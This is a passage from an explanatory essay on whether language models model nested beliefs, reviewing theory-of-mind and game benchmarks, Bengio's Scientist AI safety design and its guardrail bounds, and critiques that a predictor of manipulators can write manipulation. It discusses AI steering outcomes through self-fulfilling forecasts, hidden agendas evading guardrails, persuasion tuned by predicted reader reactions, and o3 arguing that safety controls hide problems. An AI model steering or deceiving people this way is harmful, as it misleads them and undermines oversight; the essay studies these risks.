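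The models scored low at fourth order partly because they answered at once. When they used extended thinking, their average rose to 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth. Scores also depended on the answer format. On the 900 questions about the prose versions of the stories, which include some with shortcuts, Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 34.0% to 92.4% when it could choose from seven options, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 36.2% to 30.0%. Options can give clues and let a model eliminate wrong answers, though elimination would not be easy here because the wrong options could include the object's real location and the answers to shallower questions. The open-ended scores may therefore understate what Opus can work out.

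Few people seem to reason four levels deep, so second-order scores matter more than fourth-order scores for predicting ordinary strategic text. Three of the four models got fewer than half of the second-order questions right when answering immediately.

### Looking inside the models

Two of the models that You and colleagues tested, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, are open, so the researchers could interfere with their internal processing. Both models often answered a simpler question than the one asked. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a shallower question about the same people.

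To find out which parts of the story mattered, the researchers blocked the models from consulting each paragraph in turn while they answered. When an answer was correct, hiding the paragraph with the decisive event lowered that answer's log-probability by 16.7 nats in Gemma and 12.1 in Qwen. Hiding a paragraph that settled a shallower belief had almost no effect. The pattern reversed when a model wrongly gave a shallower answer, so the errors came from relying on an event that settled somebody else's perspective.

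The correct answers are evidence against pure pattern matching, because the models relied on the event that actually settled the belief. But they are little evidence that the models represent one mind inside another. Someone who works through the chain one name at a time would work out what Amy thinks Ben thinks before turning to Carol. In these models, information about each character seemed to go straight from the character's name to the point where the model produces its answer, without passing through the other names. The experiments don't rule out nested representations in between, but a model might be able to find the right event for a nested question without containing anything that resembles Amy's picture of Ben.

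*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), by Nikhil Prakash and colleagues, describes how such a lookup can work. In its short stories, two characters each change an object and may not see what the other does. As the model reads, it stores references that link each change to the character and object involved. When asked what a character believes, the model uses those references to look back to the right change. If the story says one character can see the other, the model also uses this to work out what the observer has learned. A trained network can therefore keep a character's beliefs separate from the truth, which a rule about word frequencies wouldn't do. However, the beliefs in these stories are about objects, not about other people's beliefs.

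Language models do much better when they write down each character's perspective. In a method called HopTrace, a model first turns a story into a list of events, noting who saw each one and who knew that they had seen it. An ordinary program then finds the latest relevant event for each part of the question. Without extended thinking, HopTrace raised the average score to 70.3% at fourth order and 81.0% at fifth, while the best of the other prompting methods reached 48.3% and 42.5%. With extended thinking, HopTrace reached 83.2% and 85.8%.

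When the researchers replaced the models' lists with correct ones on 90 of the questions, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 100%. The remaining errors on those questions had come from working out who knew what, not from the lookup. HopTrace shows that an explicit record of perspectives helps answer nested questions, but not that training on text leads a network to build one for itself.

### Following a trend

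Shortcuts may also explain why language models improve when they see how others behaved in earlier rounds of a game. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, had fifty agents run by GPT-5 decide whether to join a public project. Each agent $i$ had a private value $\theta_i$ between 0 and 49. An agent that joined received

$$\theta_i + \beta N - p,$$

where $N$ is the number who joined, $p$ is the cost and $\beta$ measures how much each extra participant helps the others. An agent that stayed out received nothing, so each one had to guess what the rest would do.

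With $\beta = 0.25$ and a cost of about 30.9, agents with values of 24.5 or more join in equilibrium. An agent with a value of exactly 24.5 expects half of the other 49 to join, so joining is worth $24.5 + 0.25 \times 25.5 \approx 30.9$ to it, the same as the cost. This calculation does not depend on earlier rounds. Liu and colleagues therefore argued that agents who reason recursively should do equally well in whatever order the costs appear, while agents who extrapolate should do better when costs follow a steady trend.

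When costs rose steadily, showing agents three earlier rounds reduced the typical gap between the number who joined and the equilibrium number from 6.2 agents to 0.8. When costs jumped between high and low by shrinking amounts, the same history reduced the gap only from 15.9 to 7.3, no better than when agents saw each cost on its own. With $\beta = 0.75$, the gap in this second sequence stayed above 13 even with more history. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents were mostly extrapolating.

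Not all of their results fit this conclusion. When $\beta$ was 0.25, three rounds of history reduced the gap from 17.2 to 3.3 for a sequence whose jumps grew larger. That sequence had no steady trend either, so the agents didn't improve simply by continuing a rise or fall in costs.

Closeness to equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues treat as a sign of deeper reasoning, is also a doubtful measure of it. People in number games usually don't play the equilibrium, and a player who understands this shouldn't play it either. Earlier rounds are irrelevant only if everyone already plays the equilibrium, and the GPT-5 agents did not. Without history, they predicted too many participants at high costs and too few at low ones. An agent with a good model of the others would have reason to use their past behavior, so using history is compatible with either explanation.

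### Ten levels in a stated game

Games can also provide evidence of deep reasoning, but only if each level leads to a different move. In some negotiation games, different levels lead to the same move. Suppose two players claim shares of ten items and get nothing if their claims add up to more than ten. If a level-0 player claims three, a level-1 player claims the remaining seven and a level-2 player claims three again, so an observer can't tell level 2 from level 0.

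Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, designed four games without this problem. They changed familiar games so that a model couldn't repeat a published solution, and invented one in which five players sit in a ring. Each player asks for between 1 and 20 points and receives that amount. A player also gets 10 extra points for asking for exactly 3 less than the neighbour on the left, and 3 extra for asking for exactly 7 more than the neighbour on the right. A level-0 player asks for 20. The best responses at the following levels are 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. A model that continued the early pattern of subtracting 3 would go wrong at level 4.

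In one condition, the researchers told each model how deeply its opponent reasoned, and the model had to play one level higher, up to level 10. In another, the model saw only 30 of the opponent's earlier moves. The table shows how often models chose the move for the correct level.

| Game | Told the opponent's level: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Told the level: three other models | Shown earlier moves: all four models |
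|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49% | 89–91% | 81–91% |
| All-pay auction | 54% | 88–93% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand game | 49% | 84–88% | 1–3% |
| Ring game | 41% | 71–87% | 55–66% |

The other three models were Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro. Sonnet's best responses were nearly always correct, but above level 4 it usually stopped one step too early. So these models can carry out many more steps of strategic reasoning than people normally do, at least when someone tells them the rules and how many steps to take.

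The results from earlier moves are harder to interpret. In the modified 11–20 game, a model could succeed by finding the opponent's most common move and choosing the best reply, without considering what the opponent thinks. The high scores there are therefore weak evidence of nested modelling.

The very low scores in the Nash demand game may also be weak evidence about the models, because the records are noisy. Each player in this game demands up to 20 points. If the two demands add up to more than 20, only the player with the lower demand scores, getting 80% of it. Under the formula that Zhang and Sarkar used to generate the records, a level-1 opponent would demand 19 about 41% of the time, 18 about 24% of the time, and less than 18 in nearly all the other rounds, even in the least noisy version. They score 18, the best reply to 19, as the correct move. But against the whole record, demanding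 18 earns about 5.9 points on average and demanding 15 earns about 10.5, so a model that sensibly chose 15 would have been marked wrong.

Zhang and Sarkar also looked for explicit reasoning, such as "the opponent expects me to choose X", in what the models wrote before moving. All four models were more accurate in trials where it appeared. Sonnet's accuracy was 40% with such reasoning and 19% without it, and DeepSeek's was 21% and 10%. But the researchers only sorted the trials afterwards and didn't make the models reason this way. A model may be more likely to write such a sentence when the opponent's moves are easy to explain.

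### Persuading without asking

People usually have to work out how an opponent thinks, so telling a model this removes much of the difficulty. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, tested this with MindGames, a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target initially prefers a different proposal and knows only some of what each would do.

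The researchers set up the game so that telling the target everything fails. Of nine facts about the proposals, the persuader needs to reveal two particular ones and must keep back another two, which would lead the target to a third proposal. If a persuader reveals $n$ facts at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of success is

$$\left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^n\left[1 - 2\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^n + \left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^n\right].$$

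The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of then including both useful ones. The result peaks at 7.5%, with six facts. The target was a simple program that accepted everything it was told as true, answered questions about its knowledge and preferences, and gave no information unless asked.

When the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded in 78% of games and people succeeded in 22%. When this information was hidden, people's success rate was 11 percentage points higher than the model's, which was not reliably above chance.

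*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with o3, a more advanced reasoning model from 2025. The model succeeded in 65% of games when the target's mind was visible but only 6% when it was hidden, where people succeeded in 29%. In the hidden version, people asked an average of 6.1 questions per game and revealed 2.5 facts. The model asked 4.7 and revealed 5.3, so it often gave away facts it should have withheld. It could use a description of someone's mind but was poor at finding out what it needed to know. Moore and colleagues concede that weak planning, or trouble with such an unhelpful partner, could also explain the poor results in the hidden version.

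The results were different when people played the target. When targets were assigned values that the persuader couldn't see, o3 succeeded in 51% of games and human persuaders in 34%, though this difference could be due to chance. o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game. When targets acted on their own values and the persuader could see them, o3 succeeded in 94% of games and people in 54%. These samples were small because the researchers dropped games in which the target's first choice didn't match their values, which were half or more of the completed games.

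Most of these messages would have failed with the program. The researchers calculated that it would have given in 2% of the time in the role-play conversations with hidden values, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. Human targets volunteered information, and some were willing to choose whatever the persuader wanted if they lost nothing by it. Persuaders could also change what a target cared about. In one exchange, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

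The behaviour of the human persuaders may be the more important result for understanding text predictors. They could plan around beliefs and aims they couldn't see when the program forced them to, but they mostly didn't do so with other people. If much real persuasion consists of familiar arguments offered to anyone who will listen, a predictor can learn those arguments from text without a detailed model of the listener. This is some of the best evidence for the text-pattern view because it concerns how people produce strategic text. But stock arguments alone wouldn't have worked against the program, so o3's success when values were visible shows that it could combine a description of a person's beliefs and aims with new facts to choose an effective message.

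The scores may be out of date. Models have improved a great deal since o3, so its 6% score with hidden values is not a reliable estimate of how current systems would perform.

### Why the results diverge

DeepSeek v4 Pro chose the correct move in 87% to 91% of trials at levels 1 to 10 when given its opponent's level, but it answered only 14.5% of HopToM's fourth-order questions correctly. Gemma 4 31B shows a similar contrast. The conditions differed, since Zhang and Sarkar let models reason at length where possible, while the main HopToM scores come from immediate answers. But even with extended thinking, the average score on HopToM's fourth-order questions was 60.5%.

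The tasks are also very different. In a stated game, which requires a high level, the model applies one rule repeatedly and carries only a number from each step to the next. The most common mistake was stopping at the wrong step. In a HopToM story, which requires a high order, each added name may depend on a different event, and the model has to track who was present, who noticed whom and what changed afterwards. A model can be good at one task and bad at the other.

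Predicting strategic text takes some of both skills, in an unusual mixture. Letter writers rarely state the rules of the game or their own level of reasoning, so the predictor has to infer them, just as models had to infer hidden mental states in MindGames. Predicting a letter also rarely takes ten steps of reasoning. The predictor has to keep track of what two or three people know over a long exchange and reason a step or two about their motives. None of these tests measures that ability directly.

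### Measuring what a predictor would lose

These tests score answers to questions, moves in games or success in persuasion. A model might answer questions about nested beliefs well and still predict negotiators' emails from surface patterns, because nothing in ordinary prediction prompts it to use that ability. It might also predict the emails using a rough representation of what each negotiator thinks the other believes, but be unable to use that representation to answer the test questions.

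A more direct experiment would disable a model's representations of nested beliefs and measure how much worse it predicts text. To find these representations, researchers could compare pairs of stories with the same events and nearly the same words that differ in whether Ben knows that Amy was watching. Internal activity that consistently differs between the two stories would be a candidate. They could then replace that activity with its average over many texts, so that it no longer carried information about any particular belief.

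They would measure prediction loss on negotiations, fraud scripts and fundraising letters, and on ordinary text such as recipes and repair manuals. If $L$ is the loss of the intact model and $L'$ the loss after the change, the quantity of interest is

$$(L'_{\text{strategic}} - L_{\text{strategic}}) - (L'_{\text{ordinary}} - L_{\text{ordinary}}).$$

This should be clearly above zero if predicting strategic text depends on nested beliefs. If text patterns are enough, it should be close to zero, even though the model has become worse at questions about nested beliefs.

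An average over all words could easily miss the effect. If one word in a thousand depends on a nested belief and the loss on that word rises by 0.25 nats, the average rises by only 0.00025. The researchers would need to mark the passages that depend on nested beliefs in advance, such as the reply to "Then sell it to him", and measure the loss there.

They would also need several comparisons. Removing an equal amount of unrelated activity would show how much damage any such removal does. Removing only the model's representations of simple beliefs, such as whether the customer thinks there is a rival, would show whether the nesting itself matters. A clear rise in loss might still come from confusion about who was speaking, and no rise might mean only that the model kept the same information elsewhere. Repeating the experiment on invented conventions, such as the green border, would make it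 harder for memorised exchanges to hide the effect of the removal.

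## The case that a predictor can model manipulators safely

If the experiment with disabled representations showed that a network needs nested beliefs to predict fraud scripts, the network would contain a working model of how fraudsters think. Bengio and colleagues argue that this need not make it a manipulator, because forecasting an agent's deception differs from choosing outputs for their effects. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compares an ideal predictor to the laws of physics, which do not favor one state of the world over another. A perfect physical simulation of a con artist would reproduce the lies and the arrest with equal accuracy.

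In their 2025 paper on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues say that an AI system needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. The Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would act only by giving probabilities and would have no goals. They define having a goal as preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it acquires one if its developers weight one class twice as heavily as another.

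On this account, today's language models pick up goals first by imitating people who have them, and then from later training that rewards answers for their effect on human raters. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024), an early study of the difference between the two kinds of training, reported that language models became worse at predicting ordinary text after training with human feedback. This suggests that predicting and acting can conflict, but it doesn't show that a pure predictor would be safe.

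### A spokesperson says a plant is safe

Suppose residents near a chemical plant complain of a strange smell, and the company's spokesperson tells reporters, "The plant is safe." A language model trained on news reports learns that spokespeople say such things. If someone asks the model whether the plant is safe, it may output "yes" simply because people often write that.

The Scientist AI proposal is meant to prevent this by changing the training data. Before training, a program would turn every source into statements that are definitely true or false, a process called epistemic contextualization. The press conference would become "The company's spokesperson said on 3 March that the plant is safe." This statement records a communication act, so it is true even if the plant is leaking. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would appear as plain facts.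 Nearly everything else people write, including claims in scientific papers, would be recorded as something somebody said.

The system then has to explain why the spokesperson said it. A component called the Explainer proposes unobserved statements that might account for her words, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. For the press conference, the statements might look like this:

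| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The spokesperson said on 3 March that the plant is safe | Observed communication act |
| The plant is safe | Latent claim that the Explainer must include |
| The spokesperson believes the plant is safe | Optional latent belief, first order |
| The spokesperson wants the plant to stay open | Optional latent desire |
| The spokesperson expects reporters to believe the plant is safe | Optional latent belief, second order |

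The design requires only the claim itself. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to discover other causes, such as the author's intentions, on its own. The design therefore allows nested models, such as a belief about a belief, but they would appear only where they helped to explain the data.

Some invented numbers show how these statements work together. Given the complaints, suppose there is a 40% chance that the plant is safe, and that the spokesperson knows whether it is. If it is safe, she says so 95% of the time. If it isn't, there is a 75% chance that she expects reporters to believe her, and then she says it is safe 80% of the time. If she expects them to doubt her, she says so only 20% of the time and otherwise declines to comment. The probability that she says the plant is safe is

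$$0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times (0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2) = 0.38 + 0.39 = 0.77.$$

After she has said it, the probability that the plant really is safe is $0.38/0.77 \approx 0.49$.

"Will the spokesperson say the plant is safe?" and "Is the plant safe?" therefore get different answers, 77% and 40%, before the press conference. Her statement is weak evidence about the plant and stronger evidence about her. If the plant is unsafe, the chance that she expected reporters to believe her rises from 75% to 92%. Now suppose an air monitor gives a reading that is seven times as likely at an unsafe plant. The probability that the plant is safe falls to about 12%. The record of what she said stays in the data unchanged, because it is still true that she said it. (If she might be sincerely mistaken, the predictor also has to estimate what she believes.)

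The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a perfect reasoner would reach from a prior $P_0$ and a dataset $D_n$. The predictor $Q$ should approximate it for any statement $y$ and context $x$:

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n).$$

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it approximates this target, so an honest predictor can still be wrong when the data are poor. They expect facts about the world to play a large part in its explanations, because one fact can explain many people's words. For example, a leak would explain the residents' complaints, a worker's anonymous post and the company's sudden order of new valves. They call this an assumption that researchers should test. The assumption seems safest where people report what they have seen themselves, and weaker where most of them are repeating one press release.

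### Training that ignores what predictions cause

Publishing a figure of 12% could lead residents to leave or a regulator to close the plant. The predictor may forecast these effects, but its training must not select predictors for causing them. Bengio and colleagues call such training consequence-invariant.

If developers scored forecasts by their accuracy after publication, "The plant will close by June" might scare off the plant's customers and so come true. Training would then favour self-fulfilling forecasts, and perhaps predictors that make the world easier to predict. To prevent this, the rule covers the training objective, the way training updates the network, and the choice of which saved version to keep. What happens after release can enter a later training run only as ordinary records in a larger dataset. Bengio would also forbid training a predictor to reduce the future errors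 it anticipates, since that would reward steering even without any contact with the outside world.

The predictor can still answer questions about its own influence, such as "If the system published 12%, would the plant close?" Sometimes several different forecasts would each come true if published. Separate code, called the scaffold, then has to choose between them by explicit rules. The choice would still have real effects, but people could audit its criteria because they would be written in readable code rather than hidden in a network's weights.

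A toy example in the 2026 paper shows why accuracy alone doesn't prevent steering. A marker moves one step left or right along a line. Whatever probability between 25% and 75% the system publishes for a step to the right becomes the true probability. Every such forecast is correct, so a predictor could push the marker towards position 5 without ever giving a false probability. Bengio and colleagues rule this out with a symmetry condition. If swapping left and right would change nothing about the past or the prior, the predictor's answers must swap in the same way:

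$$Q(\text{right} \mid z) = 1 - Q(\text{right} \mid -z),$$

where $z$ is the marker's position. At position 0, the forecast has to be 50%. A predictor that pushes right from position 2 has to push left from position −2, so it can't bring the marker to 5 from both places.

The condition doesn't stop a predictor from drawing the marker to position 0, since that goal is symmetrical. More importantly, real alternatives rarely are. Closing a plant and keeping it open have different effects on jobs, prices and air quality, so the prior usually won't treat them alike. Bengio and colleagues concede that the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries exist, which they don't analyse. They impose the condition on the training process because a partly trained predictor will almost certainly make asymmetrical errors.

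Commercial pressure could also weaken the rule, which applies only to the training process. A company that sells forecasts will notice which designs its customers like. If it keeps those designs and drops the rest, it will be selecting predictors for their effects on people, even if every training run follows the rule.

### How likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor

Training that doesn't reward steering might still produce a harmful predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues derive an upper bound on the probability of this when a guardrail checks the predictor's answers. The guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing each answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with this guardrail, its deployment as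 a whole would raise the probability of harm above a limit set by the designers.

The derivation sorts predictors by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors at any loss level among randomly initialised networks, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training can raise the share at any level. Then, at every step of training,

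$$P(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

The proof is that the dangerous share after training is at most $C \times R$ at each loss level, so the average over all levels is too. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous at any level and training multiplies that share by no more than 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the limit would be 1, which is useless because every probability is at most 1.

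Everything thus depends on how large $R$ and $C$ are. The argument for a small $R$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 users, it might have to approve 100 bad replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors at a given loss level would make any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be

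$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}.$$

Bengio makes the same point with the board game Go. If one move in a hundred is good enough and a win takes about 100 good moves, random play wins with probability $10^{-200}$.

The 2026 paper says that the chatbot figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the argument for a small $R$ depends on errors being close to independent, and a network's errors are often related. For example, a predictor that took official statements at face value would underestimate the danger at every plant whose spokesperson denied a leak, so one weakness would produce thousands of errors in the same direction. If 1% of the predictors at some loss level had this weakness and it was enough to make them dangerous, $R$ would be at least 1%, however many errors the harm required.

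An appendix to the paper acknowledges a general version of this problem, which is that dangerous predictors may not be rare if networks can vary widely in ways that cause harmful errors but barely increase loss. Their understanding of manipulation could vary in this way, because well-planned lies affect few of the words in a large collection of text. The design requires training to give safety questions at least a minimum weight. Credulity would then increase loss more, but this wouldn't show how common credulity is among predictors with the same loss.

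The argument for a modest $C$ is that consequence-invariant training has no signal favouring dangerous predictors, so their share could increase only by accident. This is fairly convincing for a hidden plot against the users but less so for credulity, because "believe official statements" is a simple rule that is usually right, and training might favour it for reasons unrelated to harm.

Nobody can calculate $R$ or $C$ directly for a practical system. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that $R$ is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

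The definition of danger raises a different problem for strategic text because it uses the harm that the ideal posterior would expect, which may differ from the harm that would occur. If the company deceives well enough to fool a perfect reasoner with the same data, a predictor that makes the same mistake doesn't count as dangerous. This gap is serious because deceivers often control what gets into the data. Bengio and colleagues say that whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards is a separate question. They also assume that the prior is neutral and that nobody has chosen the data to make the posterior cause harm.

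They offer a simpler result for readers who doubt the claims about $R$ and $C$. With enough training, the predictor approaches the posterior, so its guarded deployment becomes as safe as the posterior's would be. This result assumes that the posterior's own guarded deployment is safe overall. Checking answers one at a time doesn't establish that, since many small acceptable risks can add up. The result also doesn't cover a predictor whose training stops early.

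### Whether agentic theories pay twice

The 2025 paper argues that the posterior itself disfavours hidden agendas. Bengio and colleagues were answering a concern, which they credit to Paul Christiano, that a theory might explain the data and also encode goals of its own. The posterior gives a theory $T$ a weight proportional to

$$2^{-L(T)} \times P(\text{data} \mid T),$$

where $L(T)$ is the theory's length in bits. Adding ten bits of instructions for pursuing a goal divides its prior probability by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. The paper adds that such instructions would also risk making the theory's predictions worse. A network has limited computing power, and any that it spent on a plan to take over would be unavailable for prediction. An agentic theory would then lose weight once for its length and again for its poorer fit.

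Penalizing longer theories works against a goal unrelated to the data, but a theory about a real manipulator usually fits the data better. Suppose it takes ten bits to add that the company denies leaks when it expects reporters to believe the denial, and that this multiplies the probability of each of the company's statements by 1.5. Each statement then favors the longer theory by $\log_2 1.5 \approx 0.585$ bits, so it overtakes the shorter one after 18 statements. After 100 statements it is ahead by 48.5 bits, a factor of about 400 trillion. At the same rate, even a 1,000-bit account of the company's strategy would make up for its length after 1,710 statements.

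A good posterior over human text should therefore contain many manipulative agents, as long as the text does. This is consistent with Bengio and colleagues' claim that modelling agents doesn't require the modeller to be one. But it means the length penalty can't keep capable manipulators out of the system's theories, and can at most exclude goals that explain nothing.

A theory can include even a useless goal without losing weight for poor fit. For example, a theory might match the honest one on all past data but underestimate leaks at one company from next year. Only its extra length counts against it. If it is ten bits longer, it has 1/1,024 of the honest theory's weight, and no amount of past data will reduce that fraction.

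Averaging over theories limits the damage here. If the honest theory puts the chance of a leak at 10% and the other puts it at zero, the combined estimate is still about 9.99%. But a real network only approximates this average, and a poor approximation might rely too heavily on one theory. The argument about computing power is also weaker for a network that models manipulators, because it would already be doing some of the planning that a hidden agenda needs.

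### A strategic actor behind the data

Bengio and colleagues give a more direct answer in the 2026 paper for cases in which the evidence does point to a hidden strategist. They say that the posterior can model malicious agents without being one, because it has no objective for its own published answers. If such an agent became the leading explanation of the data, people could discover this by asking the predictor for its explanations. The guardrail should also become more cautious, because a theory that includes a malicious agent should predict the harm the agent would do.

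Suppose the posterior gives 80% to the theory that the company is sincere. It gives the other 20% to the theory that the company has been planting reassuring reports so that forecasting systems will call the plant safe. The harm in question is that residents breathe in a toxic gas. If the company is sincere, the risk is 1% whether or not the system publishes a reassuring answer. If the reports were planted, the risk is 50% with the answer and 10% without it. The averages are

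$$0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.108 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.028.$$

Publishing the answer multiplies the odds of harm by about 4.2, so a guardrail that allowed at most a doubling would withhold it. A predictor that ignored the possibility of planted reports would estimate a 1% risk whether or not it published the answer, and so would publish it.

This reply is good when the theory describes the strategist's harmful effects. It doesn't help if a theory contains a malicious actor but gives the harm a low probability, because that theory would lower the estimate. The system would then depend on better theories outweighing it.

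A harmful process could also still develop in the network's weights, produce plausible explanations and underestimate danger when it matters. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a departure from the posterior, which training penalises, and rely on the safety bound to show that dangerous departures are unlikely. This argument is only as strong as its assumptions about $R$ and $C$.

### What the argument leaves open

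Nobody has a finished algorithm for contextualization. The 2026 paper specifies what the process must achieve but not how. In the air monitor example, a reading from an inspector's own instrument is a direct measurement, but if the company runs the monitor and posts the results online, a careful program should record only that the company reported them. Someone has to decide which instruments and publishers to trust, and a manipulator would try to influence that decision. The paper proposes conservative defaults and data-quality checks, but a manipulator could still attack the contextualizer itself.

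The predictor might also know things that it can't or doesn't put into words, and the problem of getting at them is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Bengio claims only a partial solution. With enough data and computation, people could trust what the system says with high confidence, though it may still withhold things it knows. He can't completely rule out that the meaning of a latent statement will drift, so that "The plant is safe," for example, might come to mean "Officials would agree that the plant is safe."

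The 2026 paper answers that a statement's meaning has to fit measurements, paraphrases and contradictions throughout the data, and that a different hidden meaning would usually fit them less well. The two readings of "The plant is safe" fit the data differently whenever a measurement contradicts an official's statement. But no instrument measures what a spokesperson expects reporters to believe, and the paper itself lists people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs among the things that nobody can observe directly. The check on meaning is therefore likely to be weakest for nested beliefs, though diaries, leaked emails and later confessions would provide some evidence.

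Bengio and colleagues leave empirical validation to future work, so the case is mostly theoretical. They suggest testing whether a predictor still distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X" when statements are paraphrased or translated, and in fields where nearly all the data are things people said. They would train the full system from scratch, because a language model trained on raw text may already have absorbed human goals. Fine-tuning an existing model on contextualized data could give early evidence of whether the approach makes answers more accurate and safer.

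The safety argument also doesn't cover misuse or agents that people build on top of the predictor. The 2025 paper describes how a simple program could act as such an agent by repeatedly querying the predictor about what an agent would do to achieve a goal, then doing it. At Bengio's talk, someone in the audience asked whether a system that predicts agents well must be capable of agency itself. Bengio replied that the problem is uncontrolled agency, and that people who don't want an agent can keep to factual questions or avoid asking what an agent would do. But a good predictor should also be able to answer "What would the spokesperson say to stop reporters asking about the smell?" Separating claims from facts protects a user who wants to know whether the plant is safe, but it doesn't protect the reporters from a user who wants to deceive them.

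## The case that a learned model of a manipulator is itself a hazard

Critics of the safety argument start from the claim that a system able to predict what a manipulator would write next can also write it. The system doesn't need goals of its own to help a user deceive the reporters. If it accurately predicts what a skilled spokesperson would say, the user can send that text.

With a language model, the step from predicting to writing is mechanical. A program draws one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The chance that this loop produces a particular message is

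$$P(x_1 \cdots x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1}).$$

If every factor on the right matches the car seller's habits, the finished message does too, so the loop's messages would include made-up rival buyers as often as hers do.

The Scientist AI would assign probabilities to statements, so getting text out of it would take an extra step. Bengio and colleagues mention training another network to generate answers in proportion to those probabilities. A user without the means to train one could write ten messages and ask how likely the spokesperson would be to send each one.

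A model that predicts what an average fraudster would write produces only average fraud, but a user can also ask it how readers will react. Suppose spokespeople send message A 90% of the time and message B 10% of the time, and reporters drop the story after 20% of the As and 60% of the Bs. B then makes up $0.06/(0.18 + 0.06) = 25\%$ of the messages that worked. A user who asks what a successful spokesperson said will therefore get B more often than one who asks what any spokesperson said. A user who picks the message with the best predicted result will send B every time.

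### From models of authors to role play

Andreas argued in 2022 that a language model's inferences about an author's beliefs, desires and intentions also drive what the model writes. He cited studies of real text in addition to his toy encyclopedia.

In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a small network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit could then tell positive film reviews from negative ones with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints, respectively. Lin and colleagues asked language models questions that people often get wrong. The models answered about 38% truthfully with a neutral prompt, 58% when the prompt described a careful professor, and below 20% when it was full of conspiracy theories.

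So the same network could write as a reliable author or an unreliable one, depending on which the context suggested. Andreas warned that people could use this to simulate users with malign intentions, and that better control over a simulated author's goals could make the harm worse. But he also called the representations in these studies narrow slices. They capture an author's attitude or reliability, but not what the author thinks the reader believes.

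Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, described a chatbot as playing a part. They called the underlying model a simulator and the characters it can produce simulacra. On their account, the simulator has no beliefs or goals, although a character can appear to have both. They rejected the idea that a schemer hides behind the characters and plays them for its own ends. Bengio made much the same point when he compared an ideal predictor to the laws of physics.

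Shanahan and colleagues took less comfort from the idea that the system is only playing a role. Someone who has sent real money to a fraudster's account gains nothing by learning this. Once a system can send emails or use a bank account, what its characters do has real consequences.

In one thought experiment, a malicious user prompts a model to play a car dealer and sell cars for more than they are worth. Buyer A knows a car's mileage but not its age, and buyer B knows its age but not its mileage. To play the dealer well, the system should mislead A only about the age and B only about the mileage. It therefore needs a nested model, which represents the dealer's view of what each buyer knows. A poor model of either buyer would spoil the lie. One person could also expose the deception by posing as both buyers and comparing the answers.

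Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models trained only to predict text, and they conceded that the distinction between simulator and character might start to break down after training on human feedback. This matters because a model of a manipulator could do harm in two ways. A person could ask for the manipulator's words and use them, while the system works as its designers intended. Or later training could make a character that the system represents control the system's own answers, although nobody asked for that character.

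### Asking for the prediction and acting on it

Bengio and colleagues describe a simple program that repeatedly queries a predictor about what an agent would do and then does it. This is an example of the first kind of harm. An experiment on political persuasion gives some idea of how much a predictor could add. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 76,977 people in the UK each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers measured how far each conversation moved a person's opinion on a scale from 0 to 100.

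In one part of the study, researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how the next reply would change the reader's opinion. A chatbot then produced at least a dozen possible replies at each turn, and a program sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of open models by 2.3 points. The effect of a small model with eight billion parameters rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model from 2024. For leading commercial models, the average gain was only 0.6 points.

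The researchers also trained open models to copy especially persuasive conversations. This produced no reliable gain, whereas predicting the reader's reactions helped. The result is some evidence against the idea that the danger lies in a model of the manipulator, since the useful part was a model of the person being persuaded. But the chatbots could already argue fluently, so they may have had little to learn from good examples.

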